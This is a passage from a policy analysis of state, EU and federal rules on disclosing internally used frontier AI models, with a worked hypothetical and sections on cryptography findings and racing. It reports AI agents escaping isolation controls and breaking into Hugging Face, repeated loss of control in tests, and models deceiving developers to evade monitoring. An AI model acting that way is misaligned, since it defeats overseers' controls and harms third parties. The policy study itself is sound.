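Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model "available to a third party for use", or for modification, copying or combination with other software. The developer does not have to release it publicly. The only exception is for third parties who receive the model primarily to develop or evaluate it. The transparency report for Model M is therefore due on 1 April, when partners get access, not 1 July.

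If Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview with more than 10²⁶ operations, SB 53 probably required the company to publish a report on 7 April, when Project Glasswing's partners got access, even though Anthropic did not consider the model released.

Google's two-week previews, such as the one for Gemini 4 Carbon, are harder to classify. If the cybersecurity partners were using Carbon to defend their own systems, a transparency report was due on the first day, and Google DeepMind had listed no model card by then. Google could reply that the partners received Carbon mainly for evaluation, since it wanted their feedback before a wider launch. It may also have published the required facts somewhere other than a model card. SB 53 gives no test for a partner's primary purpose when the partner both uses and evaluates a model.

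California thus chose early disclosure on the main question about limited access. Its exception for evaluators also removes most of developers' reason to keep outside testers away.

### What "extensively" decides

SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not directly require an assessment of each internal model. The developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses and manages these risks, and must comply with it. If the framework does not call for an assessment of a particular model, the developer may have nothing to summarise.

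The framework must also describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The statute does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that it could refer to how long or how heavily staff use a model, how closely the company connects it to other systems, or how much the company relies on its output.

Suppose ten researchers use Model M in January and the developer opens it to a thousand employees in April. If only the April use counts as extensive under the framework, the developer can begin the January use without the review, and its first-quarter summary may not mention M. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the prototype that broke into Hugging Face, so a framework written this way might not have required a review for that use either.

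However, the ambiguity matters less than Kwon and Casper suggest. They describe extensive use as the threshold for regulatory obligations, but the word "extensive" appears only in the clause on reviews. The clauses on managing internal risks and on sending summaries refer to "internal use". Once a developer has assessed M, it cannot leave the assessment out of its summaries on the grounds that only ten people use the model.

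The meaning of "extensive use" could remain vague. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not of "extensive use". Developers will probably define that term themselves in their frameworks, unless the attorney general challenges one of them in court.

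The summaries also do not inform the public directly. They are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The office will publish an annual report starting in 2027, but the law requires it to cover only safety incidents, in anonymous and aggregated form. A large developer could comply fully with SB 53 for years without the public learning that a particular internal model exists.

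### The incident that SB 53 missed

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Few incidents would qualify. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The only other incident that counts is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

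In September, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the intrusion at Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests that damage approached $1 billion. The law's category on deception comes closest to applying, because OpenAI's agents got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. But an agent can break out of a test environment without deceiving anyone, and lawyers could dispute whether the episode demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

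A wider definition would not have brought this news out sooner. OpenAI identified the link between its agents and the intrusion on 20 July, so a report to California would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. A wider definition might have mattered for the incidents that OpenAI did not announce. California sued the company on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but publicly disclosed only 27.

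The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed protections from experimental models, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. According to Xinhua, it is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the unfair competition law, court orders to end the practices, and the surrender of any profits from them.

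General laws like these apply to internal models regardless of what "deploy" means, but they set no deadline for disclosure. California announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. It already knew which company to ask because OpenAI had made a public disclosure in July.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act borrows most of its definitions from SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

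All three states use the same compute and revenue thresholds and require the public report by the time a third party first uses the model. They differ mainly in how much freedom the developer has and how much the state can check.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
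| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office accepts | As in New York |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
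| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours to disclose a critical safety incident. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot extend the deadline by continuing to investigate. But New York copied California's definition of an incident, so its shorter deadline would not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion.

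New York's office can fix some of these problems by writing rules. It may add reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency, and it could perhaps use this power to clarify "extensively", which the RAISE Act also leaves undefined. Its annual report, due from 2028, can include anything the office considers relevant to frontier safety, so it could give the public some information about internal models. However, the office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

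The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. This limit hardly affects a product sold nationwide, but it matters a great deal for an internal model, because a company whose staff and computers are all in other states may have no duties under the act until a customer or partner in New York gets access.

New York is still assembling staff to enforce the RAISE Act. In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office had hired its first full-time employee. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

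Illinois adds the strongest check on what companies write. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor each year to examine whether it has complied. The auditor sees all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer can redact secrets but, unlike Anthropic in METR's October review, has no right to block publication.

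A compliance auditor would check whether the company assessed its internal models as it had promised in its framework, and whether it sent the summaries on time. The auditor would not have to decide whether Model M was dangerous, but would be the first outsider in any of the three states with a legal right to compare a developer's summaries with the evidence behind them.

The start dates in Illinois remain somewhat uncertain. The bill's text delays only the frameworks and audits until 2028, but DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also lists transparency and incident reports among the duties that begin that year. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms that the enacted law kept the internal-use summaries and the 72-hour deadline.

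### The EU: notice during training, details at market entry

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2026. Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, the cap would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

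The Act also contains the earliest deadline in any of these laws. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the notice can be due before training is finished. The Commission then learns that a large model is coming, but little about what it will be able to do.

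The details come later, in a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. Signatories write a Model Report that gives evaluation results and describes the model's capabilities. Kwon and Casper point out that the Code requires this report only if the company places the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators would mainly receive the developer's safety framework, which describes its procedures in general terms.

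Whether the Act covers such a model is disputed. Its provisions on general-purpose models refer to placing them on the market, while its provisions on AI systems also cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Kwon and Casper connect the two through Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act. According to this recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff usually need tools and connections to other software to do real work with a model, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most internal models in operational use.

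The best argument on the other side comes from the same recital, which exempts a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. M's developer would argue that writing training code is such a process. The Commission could answer that a company whose product is AI cannot serve its customers without training models. That answer is plausible for a developer with a large business but weaker for one that sells nothing.

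Another exemption covers AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think it would not apply to models that speed up commercial development, since that work is aimed at a product. They accept that the Act's boundaries are untested. Their reading also concerns systems that a company puts into service in the EU, but M's developer might run M entirely in California.

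Their reading implies that the Model Report should be due when a developer builds M into an internal system, months before launch, because that step would count as placing M on the market. They do not develop this implication, and they expect regulators to see only the general framework for internal models. Either the recital brings the full report forward or it covers less than they suggest, and a developer has every reason to assume it covers less.

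The Code is stronger on incidents. Signatories must report serious ones throughout a model's life, even if they never release it, and the Code's examples include serious cybersecurity breaches. That example fits the events at Hugging Face much better than anything in SB 53 does, though the Code applies only if the model falls within the Act.

### Federal bills, orders and export controls

Senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, the day SB 53 became law. The bill would create an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced models would have to give the department their code, training data and model weights on request, and could not deploy a model without complying.

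The bill could give the department far more information than any state receives, but internal models could still go unnoticed. The bill defines deployment as giving someone access outside the developer's custody, so the ban on deploying would not apply to a model that stays in-house. The duty to hand over materials might apply, since it covers anyone developing advanced AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce, but the department would first have to suspect that such a model existed.

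The White House has also tried to limit what states can require. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an order of 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Even so, New York was registering developers eleven months after the order.

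In June 2026 another executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that together these measures work like a licensing system, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

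Neither measure has much effect on when companies must disclose. The order sets its timing by counting back from a release, so it gives a company no reason to show the government a model it will never sell. Under the order, officials might first examine Model M on 1 June, five months after internal use began and two months after M's partners received it. Export controls can stop a company from supplying a model, but they set no deadline for telling anyone what the model can do.

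### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

In January 2026, before Illinois had acted, Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the federal bill. They found three gaps that could leave internal models without oversight: the scope is unclear, assessments describe a model at one moment while it keeps changing, and regulators lack the information to know what to ask for.

On scope, the EU text and the federal bill support them most clearly. The state laws plainly cover internal use, and their bigger omissions have little to do with the word "extensively". One omission comes from the revenue test. A company like Safe Superintelligence, which has released no model, could spend billions on research and still not count as large if it earned less than $500 million. It would then not have to give the states summaries of internal risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would avoid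 this.

The three states' definitions of catastrophic risk also omit the automation of AI research. A developer would have to report on it only if its own assessments linked faster research to one of the listed dangers, such as a model evading control. Anthropic disclosed in a prospectus for investors, not under SB 53, that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the full automation of AI research among the challenges that California has yet to address.

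The second gap is that a company largely decides when a changed model needs a new assessment. In the three states, each developer writes its own criteria for a "substantially modified" model. A large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, so the criteria are binding, but it can write loose ones. The statutes also don't specify which earlier version to compare a new one with, so small updates may add up to a large change without triggering a new assessment.

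The quarterly summaries do not guarantee that every change is reported within about three months, because the developer only has to summarise its assessments. If it decides that M's recent updates did not require a new assessment, its next summary can leave them out and still be accurate. The EU Code goes further by naming events that should prompt an update, such as giving a model more tools or more computing power to work with, but the company still judges whether these changes have "materially undermined" its earlier case for safety.

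Regulators' lack of information is the most serious of the three gaps, and the newer laws narrow it more than they narrow the other two. A state office receives a summary without the test results behind it, and SB 53 gives the office no power to inspect a model or demand the data. Through registration, officials in New York and Illinois learn which companies exist, who owns them and whom to call, but they do not get a list of the companies' internal models. From 2028, Illinois's auditors should be able to spot a missing assessment that the state agency would never notice.

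Employees are another source of information, and California and Illinois protect those who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. These protections cover only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who just uses M every day would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws, even if they know M better than anyone. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

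Singer and colleagues describe California's approach as trusting companies to disclose and giving the government ways to verify. So far the statute provides much more for disclosure than for verification. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Model M under each regime

The table assumes that every rule, including the federal bill, applies throughout M's year. M's developer is large, has signed the EU Code and trained M with more than 10²⁶ operations before staff began to use it. State summaries are due at the end of each quarter. The table omits incident reports because nothing goes wrong with M. The last column describes a version of M that no outsider ever uses.

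| Rule | Who receives the information | M as planned | M if it never leaves the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification of training compute | European Commission | 14 January at the latest | 14 January if the Act covers internal use, otherwise never |
| California's and Illinois's internal-use summaries | State offices, confidentially | 31 March, if the developer has assessed M | 31 March, on the same condition |
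| New York's internal-use summary | State office, confidentially | 31 March, if the developer has assessed M and develops or uses it in New York | 31 March, on the same conditions |
| Transparency reports in all three states | The public | 1 April | Never |
| EU Model Report | European Commission | 1 April if a partner is in the EU, otherwise 1 July | Probably never, unless internal use counts as placing M on the market |
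| Federal bill | Department of Energy | On request, and before access begins on 1 April | On request, if the department knows to ask |
| June 2026 executive order | US government | 1 June at the earliest, voluntarily | Never |

None of these dates depends on 1 February, when M crosses its capability threshold. The state offices could learn of the crossing from the summaries of 31 March, 58 days after it happened, if the developer had tested M again by then. The public would learn of it on 1 April at the earliest. If the threshold concerned automated research, the developer might not have to mention the crossing in either document.

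None of the dates for public disclosure apply to the version that stays inside the company. The law still provides for a disputed notice to EU regulators in Brussels, a federal power that depends on someone knowing to use it, and confidential summaries that cover M only if its developer has assessed it. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue would not have to send the summaries.

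## Who is told first, and what early disclosure costs

In California, New York and Illinois, early information about internal models goes to offices that must keep it confidential. If developers published it instead, competitors, thieves and foreign intelligence services would also get it. Early disclosure has several drawbacks, and a measure that reduces one may not reduce the others.

### What others could do with the news

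The mildest harm from early disclosure is to the developer's product plans. If Model M's developer announced in January that its staff were using a much better model, competitors would have six months to prepare for the launch, and some customers would put off buying the developer's current products. This harm ends when M goes on sale, so delaying the disclosure briefly or keeping it vague avoids most of it.

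A notice can also show competitors which research is worth doing, which can hurt the developer even after launch. A company that learns that a new kind of training works, even without learning how, can concentrate its chips on that approach instead of spreading them across several. Test scores reveal little of this, but details of how a developer automates its research reveal more, which is why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's assessment.

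Early disclosure may also add to the pressure to race. A developer that finds out it is six months behind may shorten its safety tests to catch up. Leaving out technical details hardly reduces this pressure, because what alarms competitors is that the capability exists, which is also what the public most needs to know.

Finally, disclosure can help attackers. Thieves learn that a company has something worth stealing, and other attackers learn what has become possible. If a developer reports that its model can find a new type of flaw, attackers can start looking for it with whatever models they have.

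### Anonymity, confidential detail and delay

Under Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal, a developer could report to a government institute, which would announce that a company had reached the capability without naming it. An obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute when they wrote. Anonymity gives product plans some protection, but there are so few frontier developers that each can rule itself out and guess among the rest. It also does little to discourage racing, because every developer may assume that its closest competitor is the one ahead.

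A developer can give regulators or auditors the full details and publish only a summary. This keeps its methods from competitors and attackers as long as the recipients keep the details secret. An office that holds reports on every developer's unreleased models is an attractive target for spies, so it needs strong security. The public also has to trust the recipients' judgement about what belongs in the summary.

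Delay suits information that becomes less sensitive with time, such as launch plans. The delay needs an end date, because otherwise the developer can always find a reason to wait longer. For example, software security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor first and publish later, and Google's Project Zero normally gives vendors 90 days to fix it.

In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* adapted this custom to "dual-use" AI capabilities, which have both beneficial and dangerous uses. Under the proposal, developers, outside testers and others who find evidence of such a capability would report it to a coordinator. The coordinator would pass the important reports to "defenders", the government agencies and companies able to analyse the danger and respond to it.

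The comparison with software is imperfect. A vendor can repair its own program, but retraining one model does not stop other developers' models from acquiring the same ability. Defenders may instead have to replace equipment or prepare medical supplies, which can take far longer than 90 days. That is a reason to tell them early, even when the public has to wait.

Model M's developer could combine these measures:

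| Date | Who learns | What M's developer tells them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Regulator and auditor | M is in internal use, with these safeguards |
| 1 February | Regulator, auditor and defenders | M has crossed the threshold, with the evidence |
| 1 March | The public | M exists and has crossed the threshold |
| 1 July | The public | The full system card |

The public would hear of the crossing after 28 days instead of 150. Competitors would learn in March that they were behind, but nothing about M's methods before launch.

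### How news of the cryptography findings spread

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in the cryptography protecting the internet were disclosed in stages. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones, was among the first to hear of the work.

VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that AI companies had been talking privately with the Trump administration since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption.

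| Date in 2026 | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | The NSA and the Center | Developers were progressing quickly on the relevant mathematics |
| "In recent months", exact dates withheld | US government | Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses |
| By 3 December | British cybersecurity officials, through classified channels | There was a new and valid discovery |
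| 2 December | The public | AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use |
| 5 December | The public | Anthropic and OpenAI had found them while testing unreleased models |

On 2 December the NSA and two other US offices announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and named neither the companies nor the algorithms. This was close to the anonymous notice that Ball and Kokotajlo had suggested, but the anonymity didn't last. A news outlet had already reported on 30 November that OpenAI had paused potential breakthroughs in cryptography, and the two companies identified themselves on 5 December.

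In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. Both companies restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also began adding safeguards to keep commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks. They withheld their methods and, like the government, did not name any algorithm.

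#### Guesswork about the algorithms

Defenders need to know which algorithm is weak before they can replace it, but identifying it for them also narrows attackers' search. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to find and remove several encryption methods, including some widely used on websites.

Outsiders immediately started searching the guidance for clues, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected their guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the listed algorithms that the secret finding might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had heard from a source that one of those curves was "broken", a word cryptographers use more loosely than most people do. The chief executive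 of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, said the company had been briefed and advised people to assume that RSA, another common type of encryption, was affected too.

Soghoian worries that such guesses will lead people to rush to replace encryption, which would cost more than a planned replacement and could take important systems offline. Secrecy therefore has a downside for defenders. It may still be the better choice if an attacker could turn the details into a working attack within weeks, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing the details.

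#### What telling only the government leaves unsolved

Soghoian mainly objects that nobody outside a small circle can check the official account. He understands that the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret and could lose access to further information if they spoke. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian encryption standards, released one short statement that named no affected algorithm and did not seem to address the private findings.

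On 30 November Anthropic also published cryptography research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. By 4 December outside cryptographers had judged the results interesting but no threat to systems in use. Publishing the work was safer because it did not endanger those systems. For the secret findings, by contrast, the public has only the word of the companies and governments involved.

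*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) offers some corroboration, quoting the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". But he had learned of it from the United States, and he referred to the NSA questions about who made the discovery and why the details were secret.

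The NSA may also have its own reasons for delay, because it breaks codes and can use weaknesses in other countries' encryption. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses, which only people with access to classified information can answer. The US government has a process for deciding whether to reveal the software flaws it finds, but Soghoian considers it biased towards secrecy and thinks it probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

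Confidential reporting can lead to confidential regulation. VandeHei describes "a secret regulatory regime" in which the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He approves of the officials' caution, but the public can't tell which models they stopped, on what evidence, or whether they treated every company alike.

The government and the companies could fix some of this without publishing the methods. The government could let independent cryptographers examine the findings in confidence and publish a verdict under their own names. The companies could commit to a date for releasing the discovery timeline. They could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint now, which is a short code computed from the document containing their findings. When they released the document, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that the companies had not altered the document since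 publishing the fingerprint.

### When early notice leads to a pause

Besides receiving information, the NSA reportedly asked developers to pause some research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two anonymous sources who say that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. One says Anthropic has been waiting since October, and Google's work nearly stopped in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had complied.

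The NSA was also considering security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limits on what commercial users could do, and a rule that it see any significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

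Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for foundational work in cryptography, opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, especially when defenders need time to respond. But she distinguishes delaying publication from delaying discovery. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, and she doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in the subject, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

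The strength of the argument depends on how far ahead the American companies are. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates hold for cryptography, the pause has already used up almost two-thirds of the lead. With a lead of several years, a pause would postpone the discovery for nearly everyone and give defenders more time. Intelligence officials have a second reason to want a pause, because it would leave less work for China to steal.

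The pause may also discourage early disclosure. If a developer expects that reporting a finding to the government will stop its research, it has a reason to wait until the research is finished. The government would get earlier reports if it told developers in advance what kinds of findings could lead to a pause and how long the pause could last.

### Does knowing about rivals make a race more dangerous?

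*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, contains the best-known argument that openness can increase danger. In its mathematical model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster for everyone.

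A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The second team can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d* to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The leader therefore has to keep its own safety low enough that overtaking doesn't pay:

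s − d ≤ (1 − e) × s, so s ≤ d/e

With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. A leader that is further ahead can be more careful.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. The next table shows the equations worked out for two teams. The capability range is how much the teams' capabilities can differ, measured on the same scale as safety.

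| Enmity | Capability range | Risk if teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The large increases in risk come when teams learn their own capabilities. Real developers already know from testing roughly how capable their models are, so the last two columns are the relevant ones for disclosure. Between those columns, the average risk stays the same in the first row, rises in the second and falls in the third. The model therefore supports a weaker warning than its conclusion suggests. Telling rivals about one another can increase the risk, but it can also reduce it, especially when they don't regard losing as a catastrophe.

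Several assumptions limit how far even this result applies. In the model, teams choose their safety level once, the first to finish wins everything, and no team can make agreements or check a rival's safeguards. Frontier developers release models every few months, so they already have a fair idea of one another's progress, and early disclosure would only make that knowledge a few months more current. Disclosure could also reveal safeguards, which might reassure a developer that its rivals were not skimping on safety.

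In the model, disclosure is most worrying when it shows developers that they are nearly level, because each then has a reason to hurry. The top public AI models were nearly tied in the summer of 2026, so a notice that one company had moved slightly ahead internally could have had that effect.

### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Kokotajlo sees the greater danger in secret development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he argues that a company automating its research in private would leave the safety of its models to a small group of insiders. Outside experts who might notice a mistake would not know there was anything to examine. Secrecy would also let a few people gain enormous power before anyone else could object.

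Kokotajlo fears that a team will misjudge the risk it is taking. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman leave out this problem. In their model, every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking and takes it anyway. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's February report, such as its objections to the staff survey, show that outside reviewers can find errors that insiders missed.

One objection to this kind of openness is that it leaks useful information to rivals. To check a safety argument properly, an expert may need to know how the developer trained the model, how much AI speeds up its research, and where its monitoring failed. Competitors would like to know the same things. If they use the information to catch up, the leading developer's margin shrinks, and so does the time it can spend on safety.

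A bare capability notice of the kind Ball and Kokotajlo proposed avoids most of this leakage. It gives experts little to check, though they can learn from it that they should ask for access. Confidential outside review gives some of them the evidence, but a few reviewers will catch fewer mistakes than the whole field would. The case for publishing more than a notice is strongest for information about safeguards and failures, because this information often helps reviewers more than it helps a competitor build a better model.

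### Sharing internal models with competitors

A 2026 proposal called internal model transparency goes much further. Once a developer deployed a model internally, it would have to let researchers at competing companies use the model too. This is meant to make automating AI research less profitable, so that companies have less reason to rush into it.

In the proposal's example, Google DeepMind is strong in scientific research and Anthropic in coding. Today Anthropic can use its better coding model to build a better science model and overtake DeepMind. Under the rule, DeepMind could combine the same coding model with its own scientific data, so Anthropic would gain no private advantage. Each company would then be tempted to let the others pay for better coding models, and the industry would invest less in them. The rule would also let competitors' safety teams test internal models, and they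 might have found the faults in the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face.

The author admits that sharing would probably speed up AI progress at first, because companies that had fallen behind could compete again. A slowdown is also harder to agree on when more companies are near the frontier. Coding models earn a lot of money from customers, so companies would keep improving them even without a research advantage.

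In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a shared tool that cut the leader's advantage from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise the chance of disaster from 50% to 75% at full enmity. Defenders of the proposal would have to argue that winning would matter less because no company could keep the benefits of its best model to itself. That is plausible for research tools but less so for profits, computing power and customers, which the rule does not cover.

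A regulator would also have to decide which companies qualify and stop developers from offering competitors a weakened version or charging prohibitive prices. Checking access to a model is easier than inspecting a company's whole research programme, but the regulator would still need to know that the model exists. Every competitor with access is another possible source of misuse. Competitors could also copy some of the model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. They would have access to Model M six months before the public.

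### The AI 2040 plan

AI 2040, a plan from the organisation Kokotajlo leads, would make almost all frontier AI research public immediately, including algorithms, code, experiments and training runs. Model weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive details would stay secret. The United States and China would first agree to regulate the pace of development, and monitors from each country would have access to the other's research data centres.

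Anyone could request information from these data centres, but they would all share a limit of about one megabyte a second on outgoing data, and everything that left would go into a public database. The limit is meant to keep people from smuggling out the weights. Someone using the whole allowance could still copy out a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, in less than 12 days. The limit therefore works only if somebody notices the theft in progress, which the public records should make easier.

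The planners argue that publishing research would weaken the incentive to race, because a company could not keep a better algorithm to itself. They give the example of models that reason in a form people can't read. Such models might perform better but would be harder to monitor, and companies may start developing them for fear that a competitor already has. If all research were public, each company could see that the others weren't developing them.

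They also considered "filtered transparency", under which auditors inside secure data centres would publish redacted reports, and a stricter arrangement that would keep researchers and auditors on site to protect algorithms. They very roughly estimate that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, 47% under the filtered version and 14% under the strict one. If these estimates are about right, full publication would sacrifice less secrecy than it seems to, because even under filtered transparency nearly half of the progress would leak through redacted reports and staff who come and go.

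They prefer full transparency because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects that exploit leaked algorithms. Outside experts could check the companies' safety arguments, and courts and voters could see whether regulators were acting fairly. But these proponents expect leading companies and much of the US government to dislike the plan. They also concede that companies unable to hide test results might avoid tests likely to make their models look bad.

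The plan protects against leaks mainly through the international agreement, which would restrict the development of new algorithms worth stealing. If the United States required the same openness without such an agreement, foreign developers could use most new algorithms from American companies, and nothing in the plan would limit how quickly they built on them.
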